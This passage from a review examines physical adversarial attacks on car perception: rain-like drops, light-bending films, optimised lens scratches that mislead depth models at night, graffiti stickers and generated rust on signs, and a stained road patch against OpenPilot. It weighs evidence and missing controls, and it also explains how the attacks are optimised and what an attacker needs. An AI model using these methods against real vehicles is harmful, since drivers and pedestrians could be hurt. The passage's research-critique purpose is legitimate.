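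The transfer results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Three other detectors failed on all the outdoor frames, but the researchers had kept only frames in which the strip already fooled YOLOv5. This favours frames in which the sign was difficult to read anyway. The paper gives no scores for the three detectors on the same signs without a strip, so they might have failed on some of these frames regardless.

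The strips in the physical tests were pink, blue or green. Tiliwalidi and colleagues call them nearly imperceptible in the picture, but they did not test whether people noticed them. Someone looking at the camera would be more likely to take a coloured strip for tape than for wear.

### Drops that look like rain

Water on a lens is so common that few people would suspect an attack. *AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) imitates drops by blurring small round areas of the picture. It finds promising areas with Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's answer. A random search then tries different positions there and keeps the most harmful arrangement. As with Li and colleagues' sticker, one arrangement must work on all images of a class.

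Guesmi and colleagues designed adversarial raindrops for a translucent sticker on the lens and compared them with natural rain. In tests on two standard photo collections, 20 simulated drops reduced average accuracy by more than 45% for one classifier and more than 40% for another. The attack also did more damage than FakeWeather, an earlier method that adds artificial rain, snow or hail to the image data, when both changed the pictures to the same degree. The accuracy figures do not show whether a printed sticker would hide an object from a detector, because they come from classifiers and simulated drops.

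*Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) describes an attack on object detectors that adds artificial rain to an image and uses gradients to adjust it until the detector's boxes, classes or confidence scores change. The rain exists only in the image file. An attacker could not make real rain fall in the required pattern, so the method is more useful for finding weaknesses than for modelling a physical attack.

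Real raindrops can also fool neural networks. *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023) reports success rates of more than 50% with real drops on three image datasets. Nobody computed the shape or position of these drops, so they are at most selected damage. The fewer arrangements of drops the researchers tried on each image, the more alarming these rates are.

### How much loss needs no attacker

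Road spray, dust and insects can soil a lens without an attacker. The closest match to such dirt in these experiments is the set of random ovals tested by Zolfi and colleagues, which were on a real lens and had not been optimised. The ovals hid about a fifth of the stop signs and a fifth of the other objects from the detector. Real dirt could do less harm or much more, since it isn't limited to eight faint spots. Ceccarelli and Secci simulated camera failures and found that condensation on the lens was among the most harmful to a driving program.

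The comparison with random ovals also shows how an attack could pass for ordinary dirt. If 100 objects in the clean view include five stop signs, random ovals hide about 19 objects, including about one stop sign, while the optimised ovals hide about 22, including about two stop signs. A program that judges the state of the lens by the number of detections would find little difference between the two cases. To tell them apart, it would have to track each class separately, and it would have few detections of a rare class such as stop signs.

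An attacker who just wants to disable a camera does not need an optimised pattern, because mud or an opaque sticker would hide everything. Optimisation is useful only if the camera has to appear to work. In the one physical test with a random control, the optimised pattern caused roughly twice the loss of stop-sign detections that the control did.

### Film that shifts the whole view

A transparent film can also mislead a vehicle without blocking its sensors' view. In August 2026, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. According to the abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), they covered cameras and lidar sensors with a film that bends light by a fixed angle, so each sensor receives light from a slightly different direction than the one it points in.

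The researchers tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle. A shift of 20 degrees strongly affected camera-based lane detection. It also disturbed lidar odometry, in which a vehicle estimates its own movement from successive laser scans. Such errors could steer the vehicle into the opposite lane. The confidence of object detectors changed only slightly, but the positions of the detected objects also changed.

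A car 20 metres straight ahead would appear 20 × tan 20° ≈ 7.3 metres to one side, about two lanes away. The detector can still draw a box that fits the car in the picture exactly. An evaluator who draws the true boxes on the shifted picture would therefore find no error, and neither AP nor the target loss rate would reveal the attack. The error appears only when the vehicle converts the box into a position on the road. Some objects at one edge of the view would also disappear from the picture.

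The film shifts the camera's view, as a knock that turned the camera would. Unlike the stickers, it does not imitate dirt or exploit a weakness that a detector learned in training. Turning an uncovered camera by 20 degrees would be a good control, because it would separate the effect of the shifted view from any blur or distortion that the film adds.

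## Lens scratches that act when a light shines on them

A sticker or film on a lens alters every frame, but a fine scratch may leave the picture almost unchanged until a headlight or sunlight turns it into a bright streak. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, Qinlin He and colleagues at Clemson University used such streaks to make vision models misjudge the distance to a car. They released the paper in June 2026 and will present it at the NDSS security symposium in March 2027. Their attack, SLASH, targets models that estimate distance from a single picture. These include 3D object detectors, which place a box around each object in space, but not ordinary detectors such as YOLO, which draw flat boxes on the image.

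### From a scratch to a streak

Scratches cause a type of lens flare. As Dai, Li and colleagues explain in *Flare7K* (2022), dust and scratches scatter light into streaks that stay around the light source when it moves in the picture. The streaks are most noticeable at night, when even a weak lamp can cause one that crosses the whole picture.

When a car's headlight causes the streak, the streak moves with the car from frame to frame, whereas the ovals of the Translucent Patch stayed in the same part of the picture however the traffic moved.

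He and colleagues treat a scratch as a straight line on the lens or its protective cover and calculate where that line would fall in the picture. The centre of the streak is the point on this projected line nearest to the light. For example, if the line is horizontal at a height of 400 pixels and a headlight appears at (900, 380), the streak is centred at (900, 400). If the car then moves so that its headlight appears at (700, 390), the centre moves to (700, 400).

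For a sloping line, the centre c is

c = q + ((r − q) · s) s

where r is the position of the light, q is a point on the line and s is an arrow of length 1 along it. If the line runs through (800, 400) at 45 degrees, s is (0.71, 0.71). The light at (900, 380) is (100, −20) away from q, and the product with s is about 57. Moving 57 pixels along the line from q gives (840, 440), which is 85 pixels from the light.

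The streak gets fainter as the light gets farther from the line. The model multiplies the streak's brightness by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the light to the line and σ sets how quickly the streak fades with distance. With an invented σ of 40 pixels, the horizontal scratch would keep 88% of its brightness and the sloping one 11%.

The streak of light runs along the projected scratch. Its length depends on the same defocus that widens a crack in nearby glass, so it stays constant from frame to frame. The program draws the streak by brightening each pixel of value x to 1 − (1 − x)(1 − m), where m is the streak's strength at that point. A strength of 0.5 raises a dark pixel from 0.3 to 0.65 and a bright one from 0.9 to 0.95, which halves the contrast between them.

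This model simplifies the optics. Dai et al. describe scratch flare as always surrounding the light, but the model can place the centre of the streak some distance from it. A fine groove also tends to spread light mostly at right angles to its length, not along it. He et al. did not try to reproduce the exact optics, which depend on the microscopic shape of the scratch, the lens coatings and the camera's image processing. Their tests with real covers are therefore better evidence than their simulated results.

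### Four numbers for every frame

Two numbers describe each scratch: the angle of the line and its distance from the centre of the cover. The camera determines the length of the streak, the lights come from the scene, and the researchers fix the width and brightness before the search begins. With two scratches, the search adjusts only four numbers, compared with 64 for the Translucent Patch.

An attacker can't adjust a scratch once the car has driven off, although the target vehicle, its lights and the background keep changing. He and colleagues therefore look for one setting that works on average over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames of the same vehicle. The search minimises

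L = s · (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/N

Here dᵢ is the estimated distance to the vehicle in frame i, and s is +1 to make the vehicle seem closer or −1 to make it seem farther away. As with the stop signs optimised over many views, a moderate effect in every frame can work better than a strong effect in only one.

The search method, CMA-ES, draws 20 settings at random around a starting point and tests each on the model. It then moves the next draw towards the settings that worked best and adjusts how widely that draw spreads. It runs for five rounds, or 100 trials in total. The method needs only the model's output, so the attacker can run it in advance on a copy of the model.

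Most of the gain came from the first round. On MonoDepth2, one of the depth models, a search stopped after 20 trials achieved 66% to 95% of the shift from 100 trials, depending on the time of day and the direction. An optimiser shaped the scratches, so they are crafted damage, but picking the best of a few random scratches might work nearly as well.

Adding scratches mainly strengthened the attack that makes vehicles seem closer. At night, one scratch made MonoDepth2 place vehicles 23% closer, and four scratches made it place them 40% closer, but the shift farther away stayed at about 9%. Each extra scratch also made the streaks more visible.

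### Why a streak can change the estimated distance

A toy car close to the camera and a real car farther away can look the same in a picture. Depth models resolve this ambiguity by learning visual cues from large amounts of data, as Liu, Lyu and colleagues describe in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026). Some models output distances in metres, while others output only relative depths, which need a separate scale.

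An older experiment shows what such a cue can be. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, pasted cars into street images and ran MonoDepth, the predecessor of MonoDepth2, on them. When they changed only a car's vertical position, the estimated distance changed. When they changed only its size, the estimate stayed the same. The network seemed to rely on the point where the car touches the road. On a flat road, the distance to that point is

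Z = f · Y / y

where f is the focal length in pixels, Y is the height of the camera above the road and y is how many pixels the point lies below the horizon. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera height of 1.5 metres, a car 20 metres away touches the road 75 pixels below the horizon. If a streak looks like a bottom edge 19 pixels lower, the distance drops to 16 metres. If it hides the real edge and the network uses one 17 pixels higher, the distance rises to 26 metres.

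MonoDepth also needed a strong edge at the bottom of an object to detect it. It failed to detect a pasted fridge and dog until the researchers added a shadow beneath them. A streak that adds or hides such an edge could plausibly mislead a similar network, but nobody has tested whether this explains the SLASH results.

### Shifts in the depth models

He and colleagues used 892 frames from nuScenes, a set of driving scenes with true distances measured by lidar. They marked the headlights and glints on each target vehicle by hand and added simulated streaks. The table shows how far the streaks shifted the estimates of three depth models, as a percentage of the true distance. Negative values mean the vehicle appeared closer.

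| Model | Time | Random scratches | Optimised for closer | Optimised for farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | day | −3.0 | −20.3 | +14.3 |
| MonoDepth2 | night | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all | day | −1.1 | −15.7 | +11.5 |
| md4all | night | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | day | −0.6 | −9.3 | +5.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | night | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

The largest shift does not always produce the largest error, because the models also make errors without a scratch. At night, md4all places a car 20 metres away at 22.8 metres on average. The optimised scratch moves the estimate to 16.3 metres, so part of the shift cancels the original error. MonoDepth2 places the car too close even without the scratch, at 17.8 metres, and the scratch brings the estimate down to 11.9. This larger error is more dangerous if it makes the vehicle brake for no reason, whereas DCPI-Depth's estimate of 27.8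 metres could make the vehicle brake too late.

Random scratches shifted the average estimate by −8% to +6%, much less than the strongest attacks. But this control averages over many scratches, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out. It doesn't show how much the worst random scratch would shift the estimate, so it can't separate the effect of optimising a scratch from the effect of choosing the worst of many random ones.

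### Vehicles the search had not seen

The table reports results on the same frames that the search used to choose the scratch. A real attacker would have to install the scratch before a particular car came into view. He et al. therefore grouped vehicles by distance and direction from the camera, optimised a scratch on some scenes in each group and tested it on others.

On new vehicles in similar positions, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect. The 92% is weak evidence because the shift was small to begin with, going from −6.9% to −6.3%. The stronger evidence is that md4all's night estimates still shifted by +28%, compared with +31% before, and MonoDepth2's by −25%, compared with −29%. The scratches kept the least effect on md4all's daytime estimates, where the shift towards closer fell from −15% to −4%, not far from the −1% that random scratches caused. The tests did not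 cover vehicles elsewhere in the view.

The scratches also had some effect on models they weren't optimised for. In the night scenes, a scratch optimised on DCPI-Depth lowered md4all's distance estimates by 24%, and one optimised on md4all lowered MonoDepth2's by 19%. But the direction of the error depended largely on the model under attack. Scratches optimised on the other two depth models lowered the estimates of MonoDepth2 and md4all but raised those of DCPI-Depth. At night, random scratches shifted each model's estimates in the same direction as these scratches did. An attacker who doesn't know the model could therefore cause an error but probably not choose its direction.

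Some of the transferred scratches did no better than random ones. A scratch optimised on the 3D detector FCOS3D shifted MonoDepth2's depth estimates at night by −6.2%, while random scratches shifted them by −7.8%.

### Smaller shifts in 3D object detectors

A 3D detector can fail in two ways here, by misjudging the distance to a vehicle or by missing the vehicle. He et al. report the two separately because a missed vehicle has no estimated distance. The table shows both as percentages, with target loss averaged over the scratches optimised in the two directions.

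| Detector | Time | Random scratches | Closer | Farther | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | day | +0.2 | −2.1 | +3.4 | 8.1 |
| FCOS3D | night | +1.3 | −1.7 | +6.5 | 0.2 |
| PGD | day | 0.0 | −2.1 | +2.9 | 5.8 |
| PGD | night | +0.8 | −1.9 | +6.2 | 0.8 |
| OVM3D | day | −0.5 | −4.3 | +3.4 | 6.7 |
| OVM3D | night | −0.4 | −7.5 | +8.5 | 0.8 |

The largest shift was 8.5%, or 1.7 metres for a car 20 metres away, while random scratches caused shifts of at most 1.3%. Optimising the scratches therefore clearly affected the detectors, but much less than it affected the depth models.

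He and colleagues suggest that detectors resist better because they analyse each object as a whole and have learned the usual size of objects in each class. The training of OVM3D shows how a detector can learn these sizes. In *Training an Open-Vocabulary Monocular 3D Object Detection Model without 3D Data*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked the language model GPT-4 for the typical length, width and height of each kind of object. If an automatically generated training box was implausibly large or small, their program replaced it with one of typical size.

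Knowing the size of an object constrains its distance. According to Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, many single-camera detectors use the relation

z ≈ f · H / h

where H is the object's real height and h is the height of its box in the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall with a box 75 pixels high is 20 metres away. If a streak makes the box four pixels taller, the estimate falls to 19 metres, a change of 5%. A streak across the middle of the car may not move the top or bottom of the box at all. A depth model has no such box to hold its estimate in place, and its score is the average depth over the whole region of the vehicle, including the pixels under the streak.

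This explanation is plausible but untested, and not every 3D detector relies on the relation. The scoring may also make detectors look more robust than they are, because the distance average excludes vehicles they miss.

The low target loss at night also calls for caution, because the search heavily penalized scratches that hid the vehicle from the detector and so avoided them. A loss below 1% shows that the search could shift the distance while keeping the vehicle detected, but not how many vehicles a scratch could hide if that were the aim.

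Transfer tests suggest that the number of missed vehicles could be much higher. When He and colleagues applied scratches optimised on one model to a different 3D detector, the detector lost between 7% and 52% of the vehicles at night. The estimated distances of the remaining vehicles barely changed. An attacker who doesn't know the model is therefore more likely to cause missed vehicles than a controlled shift in distance. But without a loss rate for random scratches, it is unclear whether optimisation contributed to these misses or any two scratches would have caused them.

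### Tests with real covers

For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two synchronised cameras one above the other and put a transparent cover in front of each. One cover had scratches in a pattern optimised on nuScenes, and the other was clean. They used acrylic covers in some recordings and glass in others. They had no lidar to measure the true distance to the target, a white SUV, so they compared the two cameras' estimates.

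In one experiment, the SUV stood still while the angle between the camera and the main light source varied. By day, the scratch shifted OVM3D's estimate most at 15 and 45 degrees, by up to −10.7%, and the detector never missed the vehicle. At night, the shift reached +16.9% at 15 degrees but occurred over a narrower range of angles, because headlights emit a directed beam.

When the headlights pointed straight at the camera, OVM3D missed the SUV in every frame through the scratched cover and in 6.1% of frames through the clean one. The light and the streak together overexposed the part of the image that showed the vehicle. With high beams, the detector missed the SUV in every frame from both cameras, so a strong enough light can cause the failure without a scratch.

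In another experiment, the SUV drove towards the stationary cameras. The effect was strongest at distances of 15 to 30 metres. In the most extreme case, which occurred by day, md4all estimated the SUV's distance as about 20 metres with the clean view and about 26 metres with the scratched one. Acrylic and glass produced similar curves, although the shift was sometimes larger with glass.

He and colleagues report an overall shift of about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night. They cite 2.7 metres for an earlier attack with an extra optical element in front of the camera, and about 10 metres for two attacks that alter the scene or the target vehicle. These figures come from different models and set-ups, so they are comparable only in order of magnitude.

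Two controls with clean covers on both cameras support the physical results. By day, the two cameras' distance estimates differed by no more than about 1.5%. At night, the second camera's estimates were lower by 3.3% with md4all and 5.7% with OVM3D, probably because each camera saw the headlights from a slightly different angle. A night-time shift towards closer distances may therefore include a few percentage points that the scratch did not cause, while a shift towards farther distances may be understated.

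For the other control, the researchers left the scratched cover in place and switched off the SUV's lights. The average difference between the cameras was +0.1% with md4all and −1.6% with OVM3D, and neither camera lost the vehicle in any frame. This is good evidence that the scratch has little effect until a suitable light reaches it. A mechanic who tested the camera without such a light would probably find nothing wrong.

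The physical tests didn't include a cover with random scratches, so they don't show how much optimisation added on real hardware. Daytime tests of OVM3D suggest that it had some effect. The researchers optimised one scratch pattern to make the SUV seem closer and another to make it seem farther away, and each shifted the distance estimate in the intended direction. Random scratches would be unlikely to do this reliably, but the evidence comes from only one vehicle at one site.

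### A false surface in a stereo camera

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing two views, and a scratch in front of one lens can cause a large error even when the other view is clean. In a further test, He and colleagues put a scratched glass cover over one of the two cameras in an Intel RealSense, a commercial stereo device. In the area of the streak, the device reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away, although the real surface was 21 metres away.

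The camera finds the same detail in both pictures and measures its disparity, the number of pixels by which it shifts from one to the other. The distance is

depth = f · B / disparity

where B is the spacing between the two cameras. With a focal length of 840 pixels and a spacing of 5 centimetres, a surface 21 metres away has a disparity of 2 pixels and one 2 metres away has a disparity of 21. A streak that appears in only one picture has no true match in the other. If the software matches it to something 21 pixels away, it reports a surface at 2 metres. He and colleagues did not trace the error to this cause, but Dai and colleagues had warned in 2022 that stereo software could mistake flare for close obstacles.

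In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) misled stereo cameras without touching them, using simple repeating patterns in the scene that confuse the matching of the two views. On the ZED2, a commercial device, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

Stereo vision did help in Ceccarelli and Secci's simulations, where detectors with two cameras lost little average precision when one lens was damaged. The results may differ because the streak is brighter than most of their scratches, or because the tests measured different things. A false surface in the depth map does not necessarily stop a detector from finding a car. The RealSense test also covered only one scene and did not include random scratches.

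### What the attack requires

The attacker needs time alone with the camera and has to know roughly how it is built. The distance between the scratch and the lens matters most. In a calculation by He and colleagues, increasing it from 13 to 20 millimetres shortened the streak by 35%, while a 3% error in the focal length changed its length by only 6%. Small errors in placing the scratch matter less, and the simulated attacks on MonoDepth2 kept at least 76% of their effect when its angle was off by 5 degrees.

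The attack then works only if a vehicle with a suitable light passes through the range of distances and angles for which the attacker chose the scratch. If too many other lights also produce streaks, they mask the intended one. However, the attacker does not have to be present, and the scratch stays in place for every later encounter. None of the software countermeasures the researchers tried neutralised the attack.

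Many car cameras sit behind the windscreen, but the researchers did not test scratches on it. The glass is curved, coated and often farther from the lens, so the streaks could look different. They also did not test a system that combines the camera with lidar or radar, which might detect that the distances disagree. They did not attack any of the recent depth models that Liu and colleagues call foundation models, some of which were trained on tens of millions of images.

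### No test on ordinary object detectors

He and colleagues did not run YOLO or any other 2D detector on their scratched images, so it is unknown whether SLASH would make such a detector miss a car. The closest evidence comes from flare without deliberate scratches. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film another car, first with that car's emergency lights off and then with them flashing. YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD detected the car with a confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but their confidence fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4 when the lights were flashing. The effect occurred mainly in the dark.

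A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed the car in those frames, while one with a threshold of 0.25 might have detected it. The test also can't separate the flare's effect from other effects of a flashing light, such as changes in the car's brightness.

Research on removing flare from photographs offers a few more examples. In *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources Recovery* (2023), a streak hid a motorcycle and a chair from YOLOv5, and reflections inside the lens led it to report a car and a traffic light that did not exist. *FlareX* (2025) shows bicycles and motorcycles that a detector missed until software removed the flare. The pictures in both papers were selected to illustrate the benefits of flare removal, so they show that a streak can hide an object but not how often it does.

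A researcher could measure this with little extra work by running a current detector such as YOLO26 on paired recordings from a clean and a scratched camera, with the lights on and off. The test should also include several covers with random scratches. Comparing the target loss rates would show how many vehicles the light hides by itself, how many more a random scratch hides, and how many more the optimised scratch hides.

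## Damage on signs and road surfaces

Unlike a scratched lens, which affects one camera, a damaged road sign affects every camera that passes it. A sign is also far enough from the camera to be in focus, so a pattern on it can have sharp edges and fine detail. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that most physical attacks change the object itself because an attacker can't control the background, such as the sky. The main experiments with damage-like patterns on signs and roads were on sign classifiers and a lane-keeping system, so they are only indirect evidence about object detectors.

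### Stickers that resemble graffiti

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a speed limit sign. They shaped the stickers like graffiti, which is so common on signs that most people ignore it.

The researchers chose where to put the stickers in two steps. First, they optimised a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that reduced most of the changes to zero. The remaining changes showed where the classifier was most sensitive. Second, they placed a graffiti-shaped mask over those areas and optimised the pattern inside it, using photographs of signs from many distances and angles.

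The main test used photographs of the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at up to 12 metres. Stickers with an abstract design produced the chosen wrong label in all 15 cases with a classifier for US signs and in 12 with a classifier trained mostly on German signs. Stickers that formed the words "love" and "hate" succeeded in ten cases, and in four of the other five the classifier still labelled the sign "stop". In video from a slowly approaching car, the abstract stickers caused the two classifiers to mislabel the sign in 85% and 88% of the sampled frames.

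Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame the same way in each. With roughly random crops, the classifiers assigned the chosen label less often, in 70% and 60% of cases, but still misclassified the sign at least 90% of the time. The drop fits the objection about close crops that Lu and colleagues raised in the 2017 stop-sign dispute.

The classifiers classified the clean sign correctly in every comparison, but the tests did not include random graffiti, so they don't show how often ordinary graffiti would cause an error. However, random stickers would be very unlikely to make a classifier output "speed limit 45" from 15 different positions, so the optimisation clearly had an effect. It remained an assumption that people would take the stickers for ordinary graffiti.

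### How Adversarial Wear and Tear generates damage

Adversarial Wear and Tear (AdvWT), a method by Irshad and colleagues, imitates rust, fading, cracks, peeling paint and dirt. Its generative network learned to imitate this damage from 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The photographs were labelled only as damaged or undamaged, and did not include before-and-after pairs of the same sign.

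The network is based on StarGAN v2 and describes the damage with a list of numbers called the damage code. One part of the network derives this code from a photograph of a damaged sign, and another creates new codes from random numbers. A third part, the generator, adds the damage described by a code to a picture of a clean sign. During training, a fourth part learns to distinguish the generated pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the fourth part classifies as real.

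Training also has to stop the generator from changing what the sign means, so the generator must be able to turn its damaged picture back into the original clean one. It could not reliably restore a "50" damaged so badly that it looked like an "80".

To attack a classifier, the program keeps this network fixed and searches for a harmful damage code. It starts with a random code and allows each number sⱼ in it to vary within the range

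sⱼ − α|sⱼ| to sⱼ + α|sⱼ|

where α is the strength of the change. If a number in the code is 0.8, a strength of 0.1 allows values from 0.72 to 0.88. Each step tests 30 codes from this range and passes the most harmful one on to the next step, with a higher strength, until the classifier gives a different answer or the strength reaches its maximum of 1.5. At that point, a value of 0.8 could become anything from −0.4 to 2.0.

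Searching over damage codes instead of pixels keeps the images close to the damage in the network's training data. This limit loosens as the strength increases, because the codes may then lie far outside the range that real signs produce. The generator still turns such a code into an image, but a real sign may not be able to weather that way.

The resulting damage noticeably changes about 35% of the pixels in the picture. The changed pixels are spread over many separate areas, the largest of which contains 28% of them on average.

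### Success rates and the missing control

Irshad and colleagues tested AdvWT on eight standard image classifiers, each of which they trained on two collections of road signs. The first, called Hybrid, contains 14 types of sign, and the second contains ten types from a German collection. The average attack success rate was 91.4% on Hybrid and 93.3% on the German signs. Attacks with laser beams, shadows and reflected light averaged between 60% and 87%. On clean signs, the classifiers made errors in 9.6% and 3.8% of cases on average. (The paper gives 15.2% for Hybrid, which does not match its own results for the eight classifiers.)

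Damage optimised for one classifier was much less effective on the others. It fooled the other seven in 45% to 64% of cases on Hybrid and in 28% to 41% on the German signs, depending on the classifier used in the search. The table shows the Hybrid results, in percent, for each classifier under attack. The third column gives the lowest and highest error rates when the damage was optimised on one of the other seven.

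| Classifier under attack | Errors on clean signs | Damage optimised on another classifier | Damage optimised on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 25–38 | 96 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 29–34 | 86 |
| DenseNet-121 | 13 | 56–69 | 95 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 9 | 52–67 | 94 |
| MobileNet | 5 | 51–70 | 91 |
| ViT-B | 9 | 45–66 | 86 |
| Swin-B | 17 | 54–69 | 91 |
| MaxViT | 17 | 56–72 | 92 |

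Each classifier's error rate hardly depends on which other classifier the damage was optimised to fool. ResNet-18 misclassified between 25% and 28% of the signs damaged to fool six of the other classifiers, and only damage optimised on ResNet-50 caused more errors, at 38%. If the attack mainly exploited weaknesses that particular models share, these rates should vary more. Their similarity suggests that much of the transfer comes from the severity of the damage, and that random damage of the same severity might cause a similar number of errors.

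If that is right, the search would explain about 60 to 70 percentage points of the success rate on ResNet-18, but only 20 to 36 points on MaxViT. This is a rough estimate, because all eight classifiers might share the same weaknesses, which would also produce similar rates.

A random-damage control would settle the question. The search already generates suitable pictures, because it starts each time from a sign with random damage, but the main paper does not report how often the classifiers misread these starting pictures. The search then increases the strength, so a full control would also need random codes from the wider ranges.

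### How natural the damage looks

In one study, 32 people each rated ten groups of pictures on a scale from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Each group contained a real sign and versions attacked with a laser, a shadow and AdvWT. The participants did not know which picture came from which method.

| Picture | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 | 1.13 |
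| AdvWT | 3.66 | 1.26 |
| Laser | 2.17 | 1.23 |
| Shadow | 1.66 | 1.03 |

People rated AdvWT images as far more realistic than the laser and shadow attacks, though not quite as realistic as the real signs. Irshad and colleagues report a statistical test with a very small p-value, but it only shows that the four kinds of picture did not all receive the same ratings. The low ratings for lasers and shadows alone could produce that result. The test therefore doesn't support the paper's description of the damage as "visually indistinguishable from actual deterioration". The researchers could have tested that claim by showing people pairs of real and generated damage and asking them to pick out the generated one.

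The 32 participants were 23 to 35 years old, and 17 had a background in computer vision. They may have been better than most people at spotting generated pictures, but they had no particular experience with how signs weather. The study did not include reflected light, the strongest of the competing attacks.

The researchers also compared the generated pictures with photographs of real damaged signs, using a distance that is smaller when two sets of pictures have more similar features. AdvWT scored 25 against photographs from the researchers' own collection and 72 against a separate set. An attack that only recolours signs scored 37 and 89. AdvWT's pictures are closer to real damage than recoloured signs are, but recolouring is a weak baseline. The larger distance to the separate set may mean that the network mainly learned the kinds of damage in the researchers' collection. The distance between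 the two sets of real photographs would show how much of the gap is due to differences between the sets themselves.

Irshad and colleagues contrast natural damage with patterns that someone imposes on a sign. AdvWT uses a search to choose its patterns, so they belong with the imposed ones. The paper nevertheless describes them as emerging passively over time, and rates AdvWT above other attacks for how often its damage occurs in practice. Rust and fading in general do emerge passively and often, but the particular arrangements that fool a classifier may not.

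### From a damaged picture to a real sign

Irshad and colleagues printed a damaged speed limit sign that misled the classifier in photographs taken indoors and outdoors, from several distances and angles. These photographs are examples from one design, and the paper gives no success rate. It also gives only examples for simulated blur, fog and snow. In one, the classifier's confidence was already low at 20% and fell to 14% in fog. A system that ignores uncertain answers would not act on that reading, but it would then miss the sign.

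The printed sign shows a picture of rust on smooth paper, whereas real rust is rough and reflects light differently, and real peeling paint casts small shadows. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model bent signs, changes in the material under different light, or the way damage develops over time.

The classifiers also received pictures in which the sign had already been located. Some vehicles use a detector to find the sign in the street scene and a separate classifier to read the cropped picture. In such a system, AdvWT could make the classifier misread a sign, but the experiments don't show whether the detector would still find it. A detector may find a badly rusted sign from its outline even when the number is hard to read. It might also miss the sign at a distance, where the damage blends into the sign's background colour. A single detector that finds and names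 signs in one step could miss a sign or misread it.

### Patterns around the edge of a sign

Stickers and rust often cover part of a sign's symbol, which is where drivers look. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead confined their pattern to a narrow ring around the sign's edge, which left the symbol visible. They wanted people to overlook the ring, which does not imitate damage, so they trained a network to produce patterns that mislead a classifier while matching the colours and texture of the surrounding area.

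The attack was tested on 265 pictures of Chinese road signs, with a ring that covered less than 10% of the picture on average. In the best of 100 training rounds, the attack fooled the four classifiers in 80% to 92% of cases. Choosing the best round makes these rates somewhat optimistic, since the success rate fell as low as 31% to 52% in other rounds.

Ji and colleagues then printed signs with the designs that had transferred best in the digital tests on A4 paper and photographed them from up to 1.5 metres away. The printed patterns fooled the classifier they were optimised for in 78.3% of the photographs and the other three in 43% to 52%. All four classifiers read the clean prints correctly, but the researchers did not include a random ring of the same width as a control.

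The test distances were short, even allowing for the small prints. A sign 20 centimetres wide at 1.5 metres looks as large as a 60-centimetre sign at 4.5 metres, and a car should have read the sign well before getting that close. Attacks also succeeded less often as distance increased. Distance should weaken a thin ring more than a large stain, because the ring soon becomes narrower than a pixel. On a sign 30 pixels wide, a ring whose line is 4% of the sign's width is just over one pixel thick.

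The evidence that people would overlook the ring is weak, because Ji and colleagues measured its visibility only with formulas that compare the altered picture with the original. During training, their program penalised differences between the average colour of the ring and its surroundings only above 12, but on the scale they cite, differences of 10 or more are clearly noticeable.

Ji and colleagues also mention earlier attacks that imitate rust or snow on signs. One method, AdvCam, gives an object the texture of a reference picture. Irshad and colleagues left AdvCam out of their measurements because it depends on a particular type of classifier and needs a suitable reference picture for each attack.

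Snow, mud and leaves can hide a sign's symbol completely. If snow covers the number on a speed limit sign, a person can't read it either, so a classifier's wrong answer isn't evidence of a weakness specific to the model. A useful test would therefore include only signs that people can still read. To measure the effect on an object detector, researchers would also need whole street scenes and, as a control, scenes with the same amount of snow or mud placed at random.

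### A road patch that looks like a stained repair

Automated lane centring keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A neural network finds the lane lines in the camera image, and a program works out a path halfway between them and steers the car along it. The network outputs curves instead of bounding boxes, so it is not an object detector.

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) misled OpenPilot with the Dirty Road Patch, a pattern that imitates a road repair stained with dirt. OpenPilot is open-source driver-assistance software that works with more than 80 car models, and they mainly tested a version from December 2019.

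The patch is the colour of asphalt. Its stains must be grey, lighter than the patch but darker than the lane lines, and cover at most half of it. Where the patch would hide a lane line, the researchers draw the same line on top of it, so the lane looks unchanged to a driver.

The patch has to mislead the network over many frames, because the software limits how fast the steering angle can change. At 72 km/h, even if the network gets one frame completely wrong, the car moves sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next frame. Each error also changes what the camera sees next. If the car drifts to the left, the following frames show the patch from farther left.

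Sato and colleagues simulated the misled car's drive from a single recording of the road. Their program converts each frame into a view from above and adds the patch. It then shifts and rotates the view to match the position the car would have reached, and converts it back into a camera image. Finally, it calculates how the stains should change to increase the error and runs the whole drive again.

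The steering calculation is not suited to gradients, so the optimiser instead tries to bend the path that the car will follow:

path(d) = (left(d) + right(d))/2

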